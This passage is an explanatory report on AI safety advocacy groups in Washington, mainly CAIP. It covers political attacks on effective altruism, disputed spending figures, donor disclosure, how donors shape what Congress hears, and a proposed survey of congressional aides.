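Trump administration officials have been more hostile than the legislators quoted so far, but mostly towards a company and a philosophy. In October 2025, the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect it from competitors. He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

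Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior officials made effective altruism a target in mid-September 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused its followers of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. They cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

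At least one senator still invited people close to the donors. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, during the administration's campaign. The speakers were to include Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, so his invitation is weak evidence of how Republicans saw the speakers.

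The AI industry paid for some of the attacks. Nathan Leamer directs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC financed by AI investors and executives. He told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was spreading fear of AI without regard for the consequences. The newspaper also cited a report by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, which claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called such coverage deceptive.

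The $5.9 billion is nearly 300 times the former research fellow's estimate of annual spending on AI safety advocacy and more than ten times what the main institutional funders gave to all AI safety work in 2025. The total must therefore cover many years, other causes such as global health, or both, so an aide can learn almost nothing from it about how much funding a particular lobby has.

None of these attacks can explain why CAIP ran out of money, because they all came after it closed. Politico's series came early enough to have worried CAIP's donors, but whether it did is unknown.

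### Whom does the group represent?

CAIP's staff faced a different doubt in their meetings. Green-Lowe recalled that congressional offices wanted to know which part of the public the group represented, and he believed Congress was likely to ignore a group that couldn't answer. He thought good analysis wasn't enough, because legislators want laws that are popular as well as sound. He wrote that one of the most common questions was what some other group thought of CAIP's proposal.

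An aide who asks this may be checking the group's independence or may want to know whether the bill could pass. If the Recording Industry Association of America, one of the groups CAIP talked to, opposed a bill, the sponsor could expect a fight regardless of how CAIP had raised its money. Green-Lowe did not report anyone asking about a particular donor, and these questions aren't good evidence that aides distrusted CAIP's donors.

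CAIP relied on constituents to answer doubts about its independence. Green-Lowe thought an office might see one university's AI safety club as idealistic or naive but would find a coalition of 20 harder to dismiss. Small donations can also show broader support, which is partly why the Secure AI Project has asked for them. But a group can have one kind of support without the other. If a billionaire paid for the organiser who brought hundreds of students to Washington, the students would still be genuine constituents with their own opinions. A group with thousands of small donors might have none in the district of the representative it needed to persuade.

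Some congressional offices evidently did not regard CAIP as an embarrassment. Three bill sponsors quoted it in their press releases, where opponents could see its name and look up its funding. It was also the only listed supporter of a 2024 bill on synthetic DNA, introduced after Politico's first report on Open Philanthropy's network. But quoting a group in a press release for a bill that is unlikely to pass carries little risk, and other offices could have quietly avoided CAIP.

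### Keeping a low profile

Some organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks, partly to avoid controversy. Green-Lowe argued that this would backfire whether or not politicians believed it. Politicians who thought AI was just one of a group's many subjects would have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency rather than one of the thousands of other policy professionals with better connections. Those who weren't convinced would see that the group had misrepresented itself and done it badly.

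RAND is a counterexample to the first half of this argument. It covers far more than AI, yet its staff testified to Congress about existential risk and at least one senator listened. But RAND had built its reputation over decades, and a new group of five people could not expect the same treatment.

The second half has better support. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups founded by Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Politico obtained the email and published its contents. RAND said Alstott wanted confidentiality because the proposal wasn't finished. That may well be true, but the request let Politico present an ordinary policy proposal as part of a hidden campaign.

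The Future of Privacy Forum had a similar problem when it changed the title of an old press release. The original title said the forum's federal grants would advance Biden's executive order on AI, and the new one mentioned privacy technology instead. Trump had revoked the order by then, and his administration was cancelling grants concerned with "equity". Cruz called the change "Orwellian" and cited it as evidence that the forum was hiding its past work.

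Disclosing donors can also expose a group to criticism. Encode's founder told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies were its main funders, and the Washington Examiner used her statement against the group three years later. The same article reported that the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, and it also reported Beckstead's old job. Publishing a list of donors would have protected the project from the charge of secrecy but not from the charge of having left-wing backers. A group with a few famous donors can therefore choose which of these accusations to face, and its choice of donors is probably easier to defend than secrecy.

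### How donors can influence a group without giving orders

Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund CAIP counts against the simplest theory of donor control, that the groups followed their donors' instructions. CAIP was not following Open Philanthropy's instructions when it published a revised bill in April 2025, at about the time the refusal became final, and kept lobbying with its remaining money.

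Donors can shape what Congress hears without instructing anyone. Suppose ten groups each support a different law, and a donor who likes three of those laws funds only the three groups behind them. All ten groups say what they believe, but once the other seven run out of money, Congress hears only three proposals. Each surviving group can truthfully tell an aide that no donor has changed a word of its work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar claim to Politico, saying it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of its funding.

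Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, proposed a stricter test for the super PAC Leading the Future. If Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, could shut it down in its current form, Page thought it fair to connect it with OpenAI. In 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation got 57% of its income from a single funder, so it was more exposed by that standard than CAIP. No single donor seems to have been able to shut CAIP down, although it collapsed because enough donors stopped giving at once.

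In the same discussion, Dave Kasten, a Washington AI policy strategist, said that people in the field routinely heard congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wanted, because OpenAI executives funded it. The newsletter Obsolete quoted both men. People at OpenAI had argued that the company's public statements were a better guide to its views, but the offices Kasten described did not distinguish OpenAI's positions from Leading the Future's.

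Kasten's account is second-hand and concerns a super PAC whose donors have a large financial stake in AI policy. Offices may have more trust in a philanthropist who funds a charity. Still, the account suggests that a formal separation between donor and group would not by itself reassure them. If offices spoke of advocacy groups in the same way, they would say "Moskovitz wants" when describing a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, and nobody has reported hearing this.

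### What a survey of aides could find

Researchers do not seem to have published any surveys or interviews on how donors affect congressional staff's view of AI safety groups. A simple experiment would be to send aides the same policy memo from an unnamed group, tell a random half of them that one billionaire had paid for it, and ask them all whether they would meet the group. If half of the aides who weren't told about the billionaire said yes, the researchers would need about 390 aides in each half to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point drop among those who were told.

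Judging by Green-Lowe's account of his meetings, Congress has fewer than about 200 aides who work regularly on AI. Even if all of them took part, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of around 20 points or more. Long interviews would suit such a small group better. Former aides would be especially useful, because they could explain, without embarrassing the member they worked for, why they stopped returning a lobbyist's calls.
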